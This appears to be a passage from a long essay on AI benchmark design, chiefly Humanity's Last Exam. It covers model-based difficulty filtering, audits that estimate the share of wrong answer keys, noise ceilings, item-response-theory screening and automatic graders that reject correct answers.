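Ardito's experience shows how this can steer a contributor. He began with group theory at a good undergraduate level, then moved on to his master's notes. The basic models failed most of the harder questions, but o1 solved them. He then tried his doctoral subject, modular representation theory, which he says someone once called "a very big deal for a very small number of people". The models still answered many of these questions, but some got through. He didn't consider the material harder than what he had studied for his master's degree, only less common. A few weeks later, when he had run out of ideas from his doctorate, he tried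 Galois theory. He expected the models to struggle with it, since similar questions can have very different answers, but none of his questions got through. He suspects that the training data included plenty of Galois theory but very little about the calculations the models had failed.

He also tried to exploit guessing. Some of the models' correct answers came with reasoning that made no sense, so he wrote questions for which the obvious guess was wrong. This worked only once, producing one of his two questions in HLE. The organisers similarly suggested changing a question, for instance by adding answer choices, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is a reasonable way to avoid giving models credit for luck, but it also teaches contributors to write misleading questions.

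In *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers*, Dan Cohen (2025) reports that only 16 of the 3,000 questions then in the exam were on history, compared with more than 1,200 on mathematics. Four of the 16 were about naval battles, and others were long, convoluted stories that seemed designed to confuse a model with obscure terms. Cohen, who has a doctorate in history, took the history section and got one question right, which was multiple choice.

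The need for an answer key partly explains the questions about naval battles. The reviewers' instructions ruled out questions that ask for an explanation or interpretation, which historians spend most of their time on. That leaves mostly factual questions, and models can already answer the ones about famous facts. The instructions also explicitly allowed trivia if it was difficult and interesting.

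*A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* asks whether the prizes encouraged people to write questions that were "hard for hardness' sake". It gives no direct evidence that they did, but it includes two sample questions. One is a chess puzzle in which Black must force mate in two without moving either queen, a restriction that no player faces in a real game. The other asks for the widest sphere that fits into a package shaped like a quarter of a sphere 250 cm across, if spheres come in steps of 0.01 cm.

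The second puzzle requires only school geometry. The largest sphere touches both flat sides and the curved one, so its radius r satisfies r + r√2 = 125, which gives a diameter of 103.55 cm. The steps of 0.01 cm mainly ensure a single answer with two decimal places. Any undergraduate could understand the question, so by CAIS's rule of thumb it should have been too easy.

Human reviewers did remove some questions of this sort. CAIS had asked contributors to avoid trick questions, and Phan and colleagues warned reviewers that a question that merely stumps models may not test advanced knowledge. The economist's son suggested asking for hyperfactorials, which are products such as 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × 4⁴ = 27,648. All the models failed on some fairly small ones, but the reviewers ruled the question too simple. They had instructions to mark down large calculations, because the models had no calculator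 and the difficulty was artificial. The economist submitted another question with a note explaining why it wasn't too simple, and the reviewers accepted it.

Specialised knowledge is still worth testing. Taxonomists and lawyers need many facts that most people never encounter, and HLE deliberately includes questions from contributors' own laboratory work that nobody could look up. But when a benchmark mixes such questions with reasoning problems, its score doesn't show whether a model has improved at reasoning or has just absorbed more obscure facts.

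### The models used as the filter

A difficulty filter also lowers the scores of the models used for filtering relative to other models. For example, two equally good models, A and B, might each solve 500 questions from a pool of 1,000, with 300 solved by both. If the designers use A as the filter, they keep the 500 questions that A fails. A then scores 0%, while B solves 200 of the 500 and scores 40%. Anyone who saw only the final benchmark would think B was much better.

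Phang and colleagues found this effect when they ranked the 18 models on each full dataset and again on the version that each model had filtered. The filtering model fell in nearly every case, usually by several places, and never rose. They also examined ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool certain models. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds. Most other models scored near chance on those rounds, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance.

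Filtering can also change how the other models rank. Most of the 18 scored between 80% and 90% on one of the sentence-pair datasets. After the researchers filtered it with their strongest model, none scored above 45%, on a task where guessing gives about 33%. Their scores were then so close that a few questions could change their order.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026), a set of science questions from OpenAI, has the same problem. The question writers discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models could solve, so Wang and colleagues expect the benchmark to be biased against those models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad-style questions with 77%, one point ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Because the size of the bias is unknown, the one-point difference is even less informative.

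HLE's filter seems to have put the models used in it at only a small disadvantage. Grok 2, a model from xAI, was not used in the filter but scored only 3.0%, while the comparable filter models scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). This is probably because most questions were accepted only if several models from three companies failed them, and a similar model from a fourth company usually fails such questions too. Phang and colleagues suggested combining different models for this reason, although they noted that it would not solve the problem of contentious questions. The filter therefore lowered the scores of a whole generation of models more than it distorted comparisons between them.

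The models used to filter the questions still scored above zero on the finished benchmark, partly because their answers vary from run to run. A model that solves a question once in ten tries will usually fail it during filtering, then have another one-in-ten chance of solving it on the finished benchmark. The organisers kept such questions, acknowledged that the low scores were "partially by design", and warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

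Even so, the chart that opens their paper uses four models to show how much harder HLE is than older benchmarks, and the organisers had used all four to filter questions. Phang and colleagues had advised against using the same models to filter a benchmark and to measure its difficulty. Grok 2's score suggests that the chart would have looked much the same with other models of the time. Including the questions the organisers rejected would have changed it greatly.

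Filtering out questions that current models can solve can also make later progress look larger. Suppose again that the 70,000 attempts were separate questions, and that the filter models together could solve the 81% that did not pass. A new model then solves all of those and a quarter of the rest. This same improvement raises the share solved from 81% to 86% on the full pool, and from roughly zero to 25% on the questions that passed the filter.

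### Why designers filter anyway

Without a filter, a benchmark may be too easy when it is released. If roughly four out of five attempts to write a question for HLE produced one that at least one model could answer, an unfiltered version would have consisted mostly of such questions.

Experts are also poor judges of which questions models will fail, so the only reliable way to find out is to try each question on a model. The economist had mostly used free chatbots and was surprised by how much better the leading models were, especially at interpreting regression tables. A research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel that submitted questions to HLE said in the university's *hoe gaan we om met technologie die ons intellectueel voorbijstreeft* that it was "nearly impossible" to find ones that AI could not answer.

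But a filter works only against the models that exist when the designers use it. The olympiad-style questions in FrontierScience went through such a filter, and the best model still scored 77% on them in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

How much this matters depends on what people want from a benchmark. They need questions that at least one model fails if they want to know which of two leading models is better, but not if they want to know whether models can do a certain kind of work. Burnham argues on the Epoch AI podcast that even a benchmark with a score of 100% at release is useful, because it measures progress that people previously had only an impression of. A filtered benchmark is poorly suited to showing what work models can do, because its designers have already removed that work.

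### Other ways to get hard questions

GPQA tested difficulty on people and required two specialists to agree with the answer key, which lowers the share of wrong keys instead of raising it. Suppose a specialist chooses the keyed answer 70% of the time when the key is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Two specialists would both agree with the key on 49% of questions with a right key and 1% of those with a wrong one. If 5% of the original keys were wrong, about 0.1% of the remaining keys would be.

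Real specialists share textbooks and misconceptions, so the true improvement is smaller. The method also discards half of the sound questions in this example, and it needs several qualified people to work on each question. But it puts no AI model at a disadvantage from the start, and the outsiders' failures are some evidence that a question needs specialist knowledge.

Designers can also combine a model filter with thorough checking. FrontierScience relied on a much smaller group of experts than HLE did, with 42 former olympiad medallists and national team coaches and 45 research scientists. At least one other expert checked the question, answer and explanation for every olympiad-style problem, and at least two did so for every research problem. If the writer and the reviewer could not agree, they discarded the problem. This should remove many of the wrong answer keys that a filter lets through,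 though probably not all. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six physics benchmarks it examined, and suggests that such errors may be hard to eliminate as benchmarks grow.

Reviewers can use the models' failures to decide what to check. If models from different companies all reject the key and agree on another answer, the key is worth rechecking. The physics audit found many cases in which a model's solution was right and the answer key was wrong. Agreement between models doesn't prove the key wrong, since they learn from much of the same text and can repeat the same common mistake. Rechecking these keys would still have been a better use of reviewers' time than spending five minutes on every submission.

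Burnham recommends trying a few tasks by hand before building anything. The designer of a software benchmark, for example, can give a coding agent one of the tasks and see how far it gets. If the designer spends half a day seriously trying to get a model to do something useful and it still can't, Burnham thinks there is a benchmark to be made. He also suggests releasing a small sample early, from the harder end of the planned range, as a "trial balloon". If models solve it straight away, the designer has lost a few weeks instead of six months or more.

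This approach applies the difficulty test to a type of task instead of to each question. Suppose the trial shows that models solve about 20% of one kind of problem. The designer can then write 500 such problems, check them and keep them all, including those that models solve. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, the error rate in the finished benchmark is still 3%. Models will first score about 20% instead of nearly zero, and the benchmark may not last as long.

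## Checking the answer key

HLE's reviewers did not have to check each solution in full, so some answers in the key were bound to be wrong. The exam's organisers, the research organisation FutureHouse, and a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba have since estimated the share of wrong answers, with results ranging from about 15% to nearly 30%. The three groups checked different questions and disagreed about what counts as an error.

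### Three audits of HLE

Before the release, the organisers recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student objected to a question, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. This first audit found that some kinds of question tended to have problems, such as open-ended questions, questions that relied on rounded numbers, and questions from contributors whose submissions often failed review. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the set, then audited a new sample of 200. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives the final "expert disagreement rate" for the public set as 15.4%. With a random sample of 200, the margin of error is about five points, so the rate for the whole set could be from 10% to 20%. The figure may also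 be too low, because students could easily have missed errors in questions that only a few specialists understand.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search and read scientific papers, reported that published literature contradicted the keyed answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) counts 321 such questions and explains that FutureHouse combined the work of its literature agent, Crow, with the judgement of independent specialists. The literature supported about half of the keyed answers. For roughly another fifth, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

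The organisers replied with figures from a review of biology, chemistry and health questions in which several experts checked each question. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the keys. Counting a question as flawed if even one expert disagreed raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. The organisers argued that a single reviewer is unreliable because, in several cases, only one expert knew of evidence confirming the key, such as a decades-old paper.

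The error rate measured by an audit can depend heavily on how many reviewers must reject a key before it counts as wrong. Suppose that 15% of the keys are wrong and three reviewers independently check every question. They notice every wrong key, but each of them also rejects 5% of the correct keys by mistake. The measured error rate is 27% if one rejection is enough, and 16%, close to the true rate, if two are required. If each reviewer notices a wrong key only half the time, the measured rates are 25% and 8%. Requiring two rejections therefore gives an accurate estimate only if the reviewers are good at finding errors.

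The organisers also pointed out that some questions come from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders cannot easily confirm the answers in the literature. This is a fair objection to FutureHouse's method, since a contributor may know something that nobody has published. But it is also a problem for the benchmark, because if only one laboratory can check an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong.

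Their last objection was that some outside reviewers had checked multiple-choice questions by looking for a source that would settle the question without the options. These questions ask for the most plausible of the available options, so the keyed answer can be the best of five even if a specialist would not have given it unprompted.

### Repairing the questions

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to check and correct all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and a question that they all kept failing could go back to the experts. Alibaba's experts then made the final decision. They kept a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were right.

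| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams of specialists each proposed corrections, AI models generated further suggestions, and the experts at Alibaba chose or combined them. They attempted this only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could establish the right answer. They therefore classified most of the questions they doubted in engineering and the humanities as uncertain, whether or not anything was wrong with them.

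The table also does not show that 73% of HLE is flawed, because many revisions changed only the written solution, which has no effect on a model's score. Zhai and colleagues do not say how many revisions changed the question or the answer, but their test results allow an estimate. If only these questions changed, a model's overall gain equals its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the set. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions, which implies a share of 26%. The results for four of the other six models also imply 26%, and those for the remaining two imply 24% and 29%.

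The tests covered text-only questions, and about a quarter of these had a new question or answer. If the same share applies to questions with images, about 650 of the 1,143 revisions (57%) changed the question or answer. The proportion would be closer to half if few of the revised questions had images.

Zhai and colleagues name eight models, but their results table covers seven. Each score is the average of five attempts, in per cent:

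| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Change in points | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | +7.8 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | +7.9 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | +10.0 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | +8.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | +8.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
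| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | +11.5 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | +9.1 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The revision broke a tie between two models but otherwise left the order unchanged. It did shrink Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from seven points to five.

Before the revision, the models scored between 8% and 20% on the questions that later changed. Some of these questions probably had only minor faults. In computer science, for instance, nearly all the faults in question wording were errors of notation or formatting. Faults in the answers were more serious. In every subject, about 70% or more of them were wrong answers, and in biology and medicine 97% were.

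One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, because the acceptance rule compares two probabilities that are equal in theory. An engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware might still defend the original answer.

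Other cases are harder to dispute. A chemistry question used mutually inconsistent molecular masses, so no answer could be correct. The writer of a database question filtered the data first to reduce how much had to be read, although the question had ruled that out. In a geometry question, the answer key's formula looked plausible but gave wrong results when the experts worked out small cases.

After the revision, most models did better on the changed questions than on the rest. If the changed questions make up 26% of the set, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 43% on them and 24% on the others, while GPT-5.2 scored about 52% and 40%. One likely reason is that easy questions with wrong keys could pass HLE's difficulty filter, and correcting the keys made them easy again. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong answers. But AI models helped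 to find the corrections, so the new key may also favour answers that models tend to give. The published scores don't show how much each effect contributes, so some of the gain may not come from better keys.

### Comparing the estimates

| Check | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE organisers | Sample of 200 from the whole set | Disagreement after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
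| HLE organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement among several reviewers | about 18% |
| HLE organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | One dissenting reviewer | 25% |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Conflict with published literature | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | A change to the question or answer | about 26% (calculated) |

The 15.4% and 29% figures describe different sets of questions, so they can't be compared directly. Experts disagree more often about biology and medicine than about mathematics, which makes up 41% of HLE. The 18% and 29% figures describe more similar sets of questions, and most of the difference between them disappears when the organisers count single dissenters.

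The most comparable estimates for the whole set are 15.4% and 26%. Zhai and colleagues counted notation corrections that a student solving the problem might have ignored, but they also left 689 questions unresolved, and some of those must be wrong too. It seems safe to conclude that at least one question in ten is flawed, and the true share may well be one in five.

### The noise ceiling

A model that answers every sound question correctly will still lose points on the flawed ones. The highest score that an honest solver can expect is called the noise ceiling. If a share f of the questions are flawed and a good solver matches the key on a share g of those by luck, then

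ceiling = (1 − f) + f × g.

A model will almost never match a wrong number in the key by accident, so g, the chance of matching the key on a flawed question, is close to zero for such questions. For an ambiguous question with two equally likely readings, g is about one half. If 15.4% of HLE is flawed, the ceiling on scores is 84.6% when g is zero and 87.7% when g is 20%. If 26% is flawed, the ceilings are 74% and 79%.

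Under the estimate that 15.4% of the questions are flawed, a model that scores 80% still has some sound questions left to solve. Under the 26% estimate, the same score is above the ceiling of 74%, which should not happen unless the estimate or the score is wrong.

If a model scores 90% on a benchmark on which auditors consider 15.4% of the questions flawed, it must have matched the answer key on at least 35% of the flawed questions, even if it solved every sound one. If it solved only 95% of the sound questions, that figure rises to 63%. Luck could explain this if most of the flawed questions were ambiguous and the model usually guessed what the writer meant.

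The auditors may have rejected too many correct keys. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, which is useful evidence about the accuracy of its keys. The answers are nearly impossible to guess, so unless the model had somehow learned wrong answers, at most about one of the 43 problems can still have a wrong key.

The other possibility is that the model has learned the faulty keys, either from the benchmark or from training data with the same mistakes. Anyone with a list of wrong keys can test for this by checking how often a model agrees with them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) did so for reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels their method had identified as probably wrong, compared with 38% for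 similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its very large collection of training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. They could not tell which, because Skywork has not released the data.

The HLE organisers expect models to reach the ceiling eventually. They have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting and extending, so that researchers can move to it when scores on the original stop being informative.

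### Flawed questions among the failures

Flawed questions build up among a model's failures for the same reason that they pass a difficulty filter: the model solves the sound ones. If a model solves a share s of the sound questions and none of the flawed ones, the flawed share of its failures is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)).

With 10% of the questions flawed:

| Sound questions solved | Score | Flawed share of the failures |
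|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model in the fourth row fails 90 of the 900 sound questions and all 100 flawed ones. Only a tenth of the questions are flawed, but they account for more than half of the failures, so someone who reads only the failures may conclude that most of the benchmark is broken. To estimate the flawed share of the whole benchmark, the reader has to multiply the 53% of failures that come from flawed questions by the 19% of questions that the model failed, which gives 10%. This is a minimum, since the model may have matched some wrong keys.

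In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found this pattern in four sets of medical questions. They gave 3,076 questions to fourteen models, grouped the questions by how twelve of the models did, and had another model audit some of the answer keys. The audit found fault with 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve had missed (61%), 60 of the 445 on which the leading models disagreed (13%), and none of the 60 it checked that all twelve had answered correctly.

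At most 125 of the 3,076 questions were flagged, or about 4%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since most of the questions were not audited, and a sample of 60 could easily contain no errors even if a few per cent of the group it came from were faulty. But the rate is far below 61%. A model made these judgements, and no clinician has confirmed them. Of the 65 faults among the questions that every model missed, only 18 were clearly wrong keys. Most of the others involved ambiguous wording or a second defensible answer.

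OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified calls for the same caution, because it concentrated on tasks that models often failed.

If auditors check only the answers that were marked wrong, their corrections can only raise a model's score, because they never find the questions where the model matched an error in the answer key. A fair revision therefore also needs to check at least a random sample of the answers that were marked correct.

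When models score near the maximum, flawed questions can decide their ranking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu, et al., 2025) describes an earlier correction of GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Of the models compared, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on the original version and the second-highest on the corrected one. Strong models solve nearly all of the sound problems in GSM8K, so their order had depended largely on how they answered the flawed ones.

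### Finding wrong keys from the models' answers

Flawed questions are concentrated among those that models get wrong, so reviewers can use the models' answers to decide which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question high-school exam. Other questions that nearly every model failed were simply hard, or depended on an image or an earlier question.

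Agreement among models on one alternative answer is a stronger sign that the key may be wrong. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer on 94 of the questions that all twelve missed. The auditing model found a fault in 59 of these. It agreed with the key on the other 35, so the models had probably made the same mistake.

Better methods also account for which models fail. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, so if the weak models do better, the key may be wrong. Truong and colleagues measured how strongly success on each question correlated with success on the others, then gave human experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. The experts found real flaws in up to 84% of them.

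Some of the flaws would have been hard to spot otherwise. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software misread the numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three, which removed the correct option. In a chemistry question, someone had cut the options from five to four and deleted the correct one.

This method assumes that the benchmark measures a single ability. A model that is good at mathematics but weak at history may do well on HLE overall and still fail valid history questions. Those questions can then look suspicious just because there are so few of them.

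Item response theory, which comes from the statistics of educational testing, gives a more detailed description of each question. Land and Bikel use a version in which the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The value c is the chance that a very weak model's answer matches the key, and d is the same chance for an extremely strong model. On a sound question, d should be close to 1, however difficult the question is. If the key is wrong, d should be close to 0, because stronger models are more likely to choose the true answer instead.

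Take a four-option question with a = 1.5, b = 0 and c = 0.25:

| Ability of the model | Chance of matching a right key (d = 1) | Chance of matching a wrong key (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 29% | 24% |
| 0 (average) | 63% | 13% |
| 2 (strong) | 96% | 1% |

Suppose the weak model matches the key and the other two do not. This result has a probability of about 0.4% if the key is right and 21% if it is wrong, so the answers are 54 times as likely with a wrong key. Land and Bikel make the same comparison for every question, but first find the values of a, b and c that best fit the answers under each assumption about d.

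They applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, most of which ask which of several responses is best. Among the 200 most suspicious questions with a clear verdict, 95% had a wrong label. GPT-5.4 produced these verdicts by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so the verdicts may repeat those models' mistakes. Leaving GPT-5.4's own answers out of the analysis made almost no difference.

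The method needs many models. With all 114, 98% of the top 100 questions had wrong labels, compared with 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), most of the statistics took under half a minute to calculate for each of three benchmarks. Running all the models is expensive, unless someone has already published their answers to each question.

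These methods work worst on a new, very hard benchmark. When HLE appeared, most models scored below 10%, so on most questions strong and weak models showed no difference to analyse. Land and Bikel had to exclude 1,685 questions from their main analysis because every model except the reward models gave the same answer. Errors become easier to detect as models improve, but by then people may have relied on the benchmark for years.

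A sound question can also mislead strong models more than weak ones. If weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer, the results look as they would if the answer key were wrong. Land and Bikel therefore treat their results as a list of questions for people to review, and *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also distinguishes flagging a question from confirming a defect.

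### What repair costs

If two specialists each spent an hour on every question in HLE and charged $100 an hour, a full check would cost $500,000, as much as the original prize fund. Settling their disagreements and writing corrections would cost extra. Zhai and colleagues used two outside teams and their own experts, and still left more than a quarter of the questions unresolved.

Estimating the noise ceiling is much cheaper. At the same rates, checking a random sample of 200 questions would cost $40,000 and give the share of flawed questions to within about five percentage points, but it would correct only the errors in the sample.

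Statistical screening makes errors easier to find. Land and Bikel's method flagged 874 questions, and about 81% of those, or roughly 700, had a wrong label or no single best answer. A reviewer reading questions at random would find such a flaw in only about one in 15. But about 3% of the 18,290 unflagged questions in the analysis were also flawed, which adds around 550. Correcting every flagged question would therefore fix little more than half of the flawed questions.

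AI models can help check benchmark questions. Truong and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to review the first 100 questions in GSM8K and explain any fault it found, so that a person only had to check the explanation. Of the questions o1 called invalid, 98% were invalid. However, in most of these the key was correct and the grader had rejected correct answers because of their format, which is easier to recognise than a mistake in advanced chemistry.

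Corrections also make older results harder to use. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the original HLE and 43% on the revised version, so a newer model's score on the revised set is comparable only with other scores on that set. Evaluators then have to rerun older models, if they are still available, or rescore their saved answers. And a correction does not fix benchmarks that have already copied the questions. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU, in later benchmarks whose makers had reused the old answers without checking them.

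## Marking short answers automatically

A grader can mark a correct response wrong even when the answer key is right. One question in PHYBench, a set of physics problems, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth resting on top, where each ball has weight P. The key is √6·P/18. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) and got no credit, although the two are equal. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key.

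The example comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a September 2026 audit by a Yale-led team. In two of the six benchmarks it covers, mistakes of this kind outnumbered the model's own by more than ten to one.

### From a response to a mark

To mark a short answer, a program has to find the final answer in the response, convert it to a standard form, and test whether it is equivalent to the answer key. For numerical answers, it also needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the key that still counts as correct.

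Marking programs can have difficulty finding a model's answer because models surround it with explanation. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On one of them, SECURE, the marking program takes the first option letter in a response as the answer. One model wrote explanations instead of letters and scored 48 points below comparable models. On RedSage-Bench, the official settings cut off a response at its first line break. Qwen3.6 starts by reasoning, so the program received nothing to mark. When the researchers let the model finish, its score rose by 85.9 points.

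Benchmarks also need a rule for responses that contain no recognisable answer. One task in CTI-Bench excludes them from the score. Gemma-4 gave recognisable answers to two of 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. Berriche and colleagues measured 70.9% with standardised prompts, settings and grading, so neither figure describes the model well.

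Converting an answer to a standard form usually means removing differences in capital letters, spacing and punctuation, but many other differences remain. *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a set of exam questions, lists some that cause exact matching to fail, such as "Option A is correct" when the key is "A", or "Obama" when the key is "Barack Obama". Units need more care, because a program that ignores them will reject "180 minutes" when the key is "3 hours", and accept "3 minutes".

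A looser matching rule accepts more correct answers, but it can also accept wrong ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared matching rules with human marks on 141 answers to general-knowledge questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any response containing the reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Such a rule would accept "Sydney, not Canberra" as the capital of Australia because the response contains "Canberra".

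To compare two formulas, a program can rearrange both algebraically or substitute numbers and check whether the results match. With P = 1, both answers to the rope problem come to 0.1361. Testing a few random values will reveal most differences, but two formulas can agree on every value tested and differ elsewhere. For example, √(x²) equals x for positive numbers but not for negative ones. No algorithm can decide equality for every pair of formulas that use ordinary functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values. PHYBench's grader uses an "expression edit distance", based on how much one formula would have to change to become the other. This allows partial credit for answers that are nearly right, but equal formulas can look very different.

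The right tolerance depends on the question. A diver who falls ten metres hits the water at 14.0 m/s if gravity is 9.8 m/s², and at 14.1 m/s if the solver rounds gravity to 10, so a grader for such problems might reasonably allow a difference of 1% or 2%. But in the problem of the 100 points on a circle, the joining lines cut the disc into 3,926,176 regions, and a tolerance of 1% would accept more than 78,000 wrong answers. One of them is 3,921,225, the number of places where the lines cross, which a model could easily report by mistake.

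### How often rules reject correct answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs for marking mathematics. They took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, collected responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label the responses. In a check of 1,000 labels, GPT-4o's labels closely matched human judgement.

More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct. But the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. On a set of general science questions, one program rejected more than 40%. It also did worse at marking answers from stronger models, which solve more complicated questions and so give answers in more complicated forms.

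If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the grader falsely rejects a share r of its correct answers and falsely accepts a share a of its wrong ones, the expected score is

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

If an automatic marker rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that answers 90% correctly scores 77%. This does little harm to comparisons if the rejection rate is the same for every model, but different rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 80% correctly and has 14% of its correct answers rejected, while another answers 78% correctly and has 8% rejected. The better model scores 69% and the worse one 72%.

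Something similar seems to have happened on PHYBench. Under its original grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 39.5%, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5%. After the Yale team removed 13 flawed questions out of 100 and changed the grader, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6-Sol narrowly first. Removing 13 questions could not by itself have closed the 20-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol.

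### The Yale physics audit

The audit covered text-only questions with a definite final answer from six benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw mainly on existing exercises and examinations. Experts wrote original questions for CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory), CritPt (research-level problems) and the physics part of HLE.

For the first three and HLE, the team ran GPT-5.6-Sol and collected the 250 questions on which the original grader rejected every attempt. Physics doctoral students then decided whether the item, the grader or the model was at fault. They counted a case as a flawed item if the question or answer key was defective, even when the grader had also made a mistake. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, a specialist in the relevant subfield checked each selected question, whether or not the model had failed it.

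| Benchmark | Errors | Flawed item | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | 308 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

On the three sets from public sources, 148 of the 152 audited cases were not the model's fault. Grader errors account for 88 of the 130 cases (68%) from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which rely on rules to mark answers, but only 7 of the 120 cases (6%) from UGPhysics and HLE, which use an LLM judge, alone or as a backup to rules.

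The auditors removed flawed questions from the first four benchmarks and repaired them where possible in the other two. They then tested the models again, using HLE's instructions for the judge on all six. These are GPT-5.6-Sol's scores:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 74 | 94.6% |
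| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 82 | 92.1% |
| HLE physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |

The scores are averages over four attempts, except for the original CritPt score, which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measured over five.

The two scores in each row come from different sets of questions, which matters most for HLE. GPT-5.6-Sol originally got about 95 of the 202 questions right on average. If all of those were among the 116 that the auditors kept, dropping the other 86 would alone have raised the score to 82%, without any change to the grading. The improvement therefore depends on whether the auditors were right to drop them. They rejected 43% of the questions, far more than the 15% to 26% that audits of the whole exam suggest.

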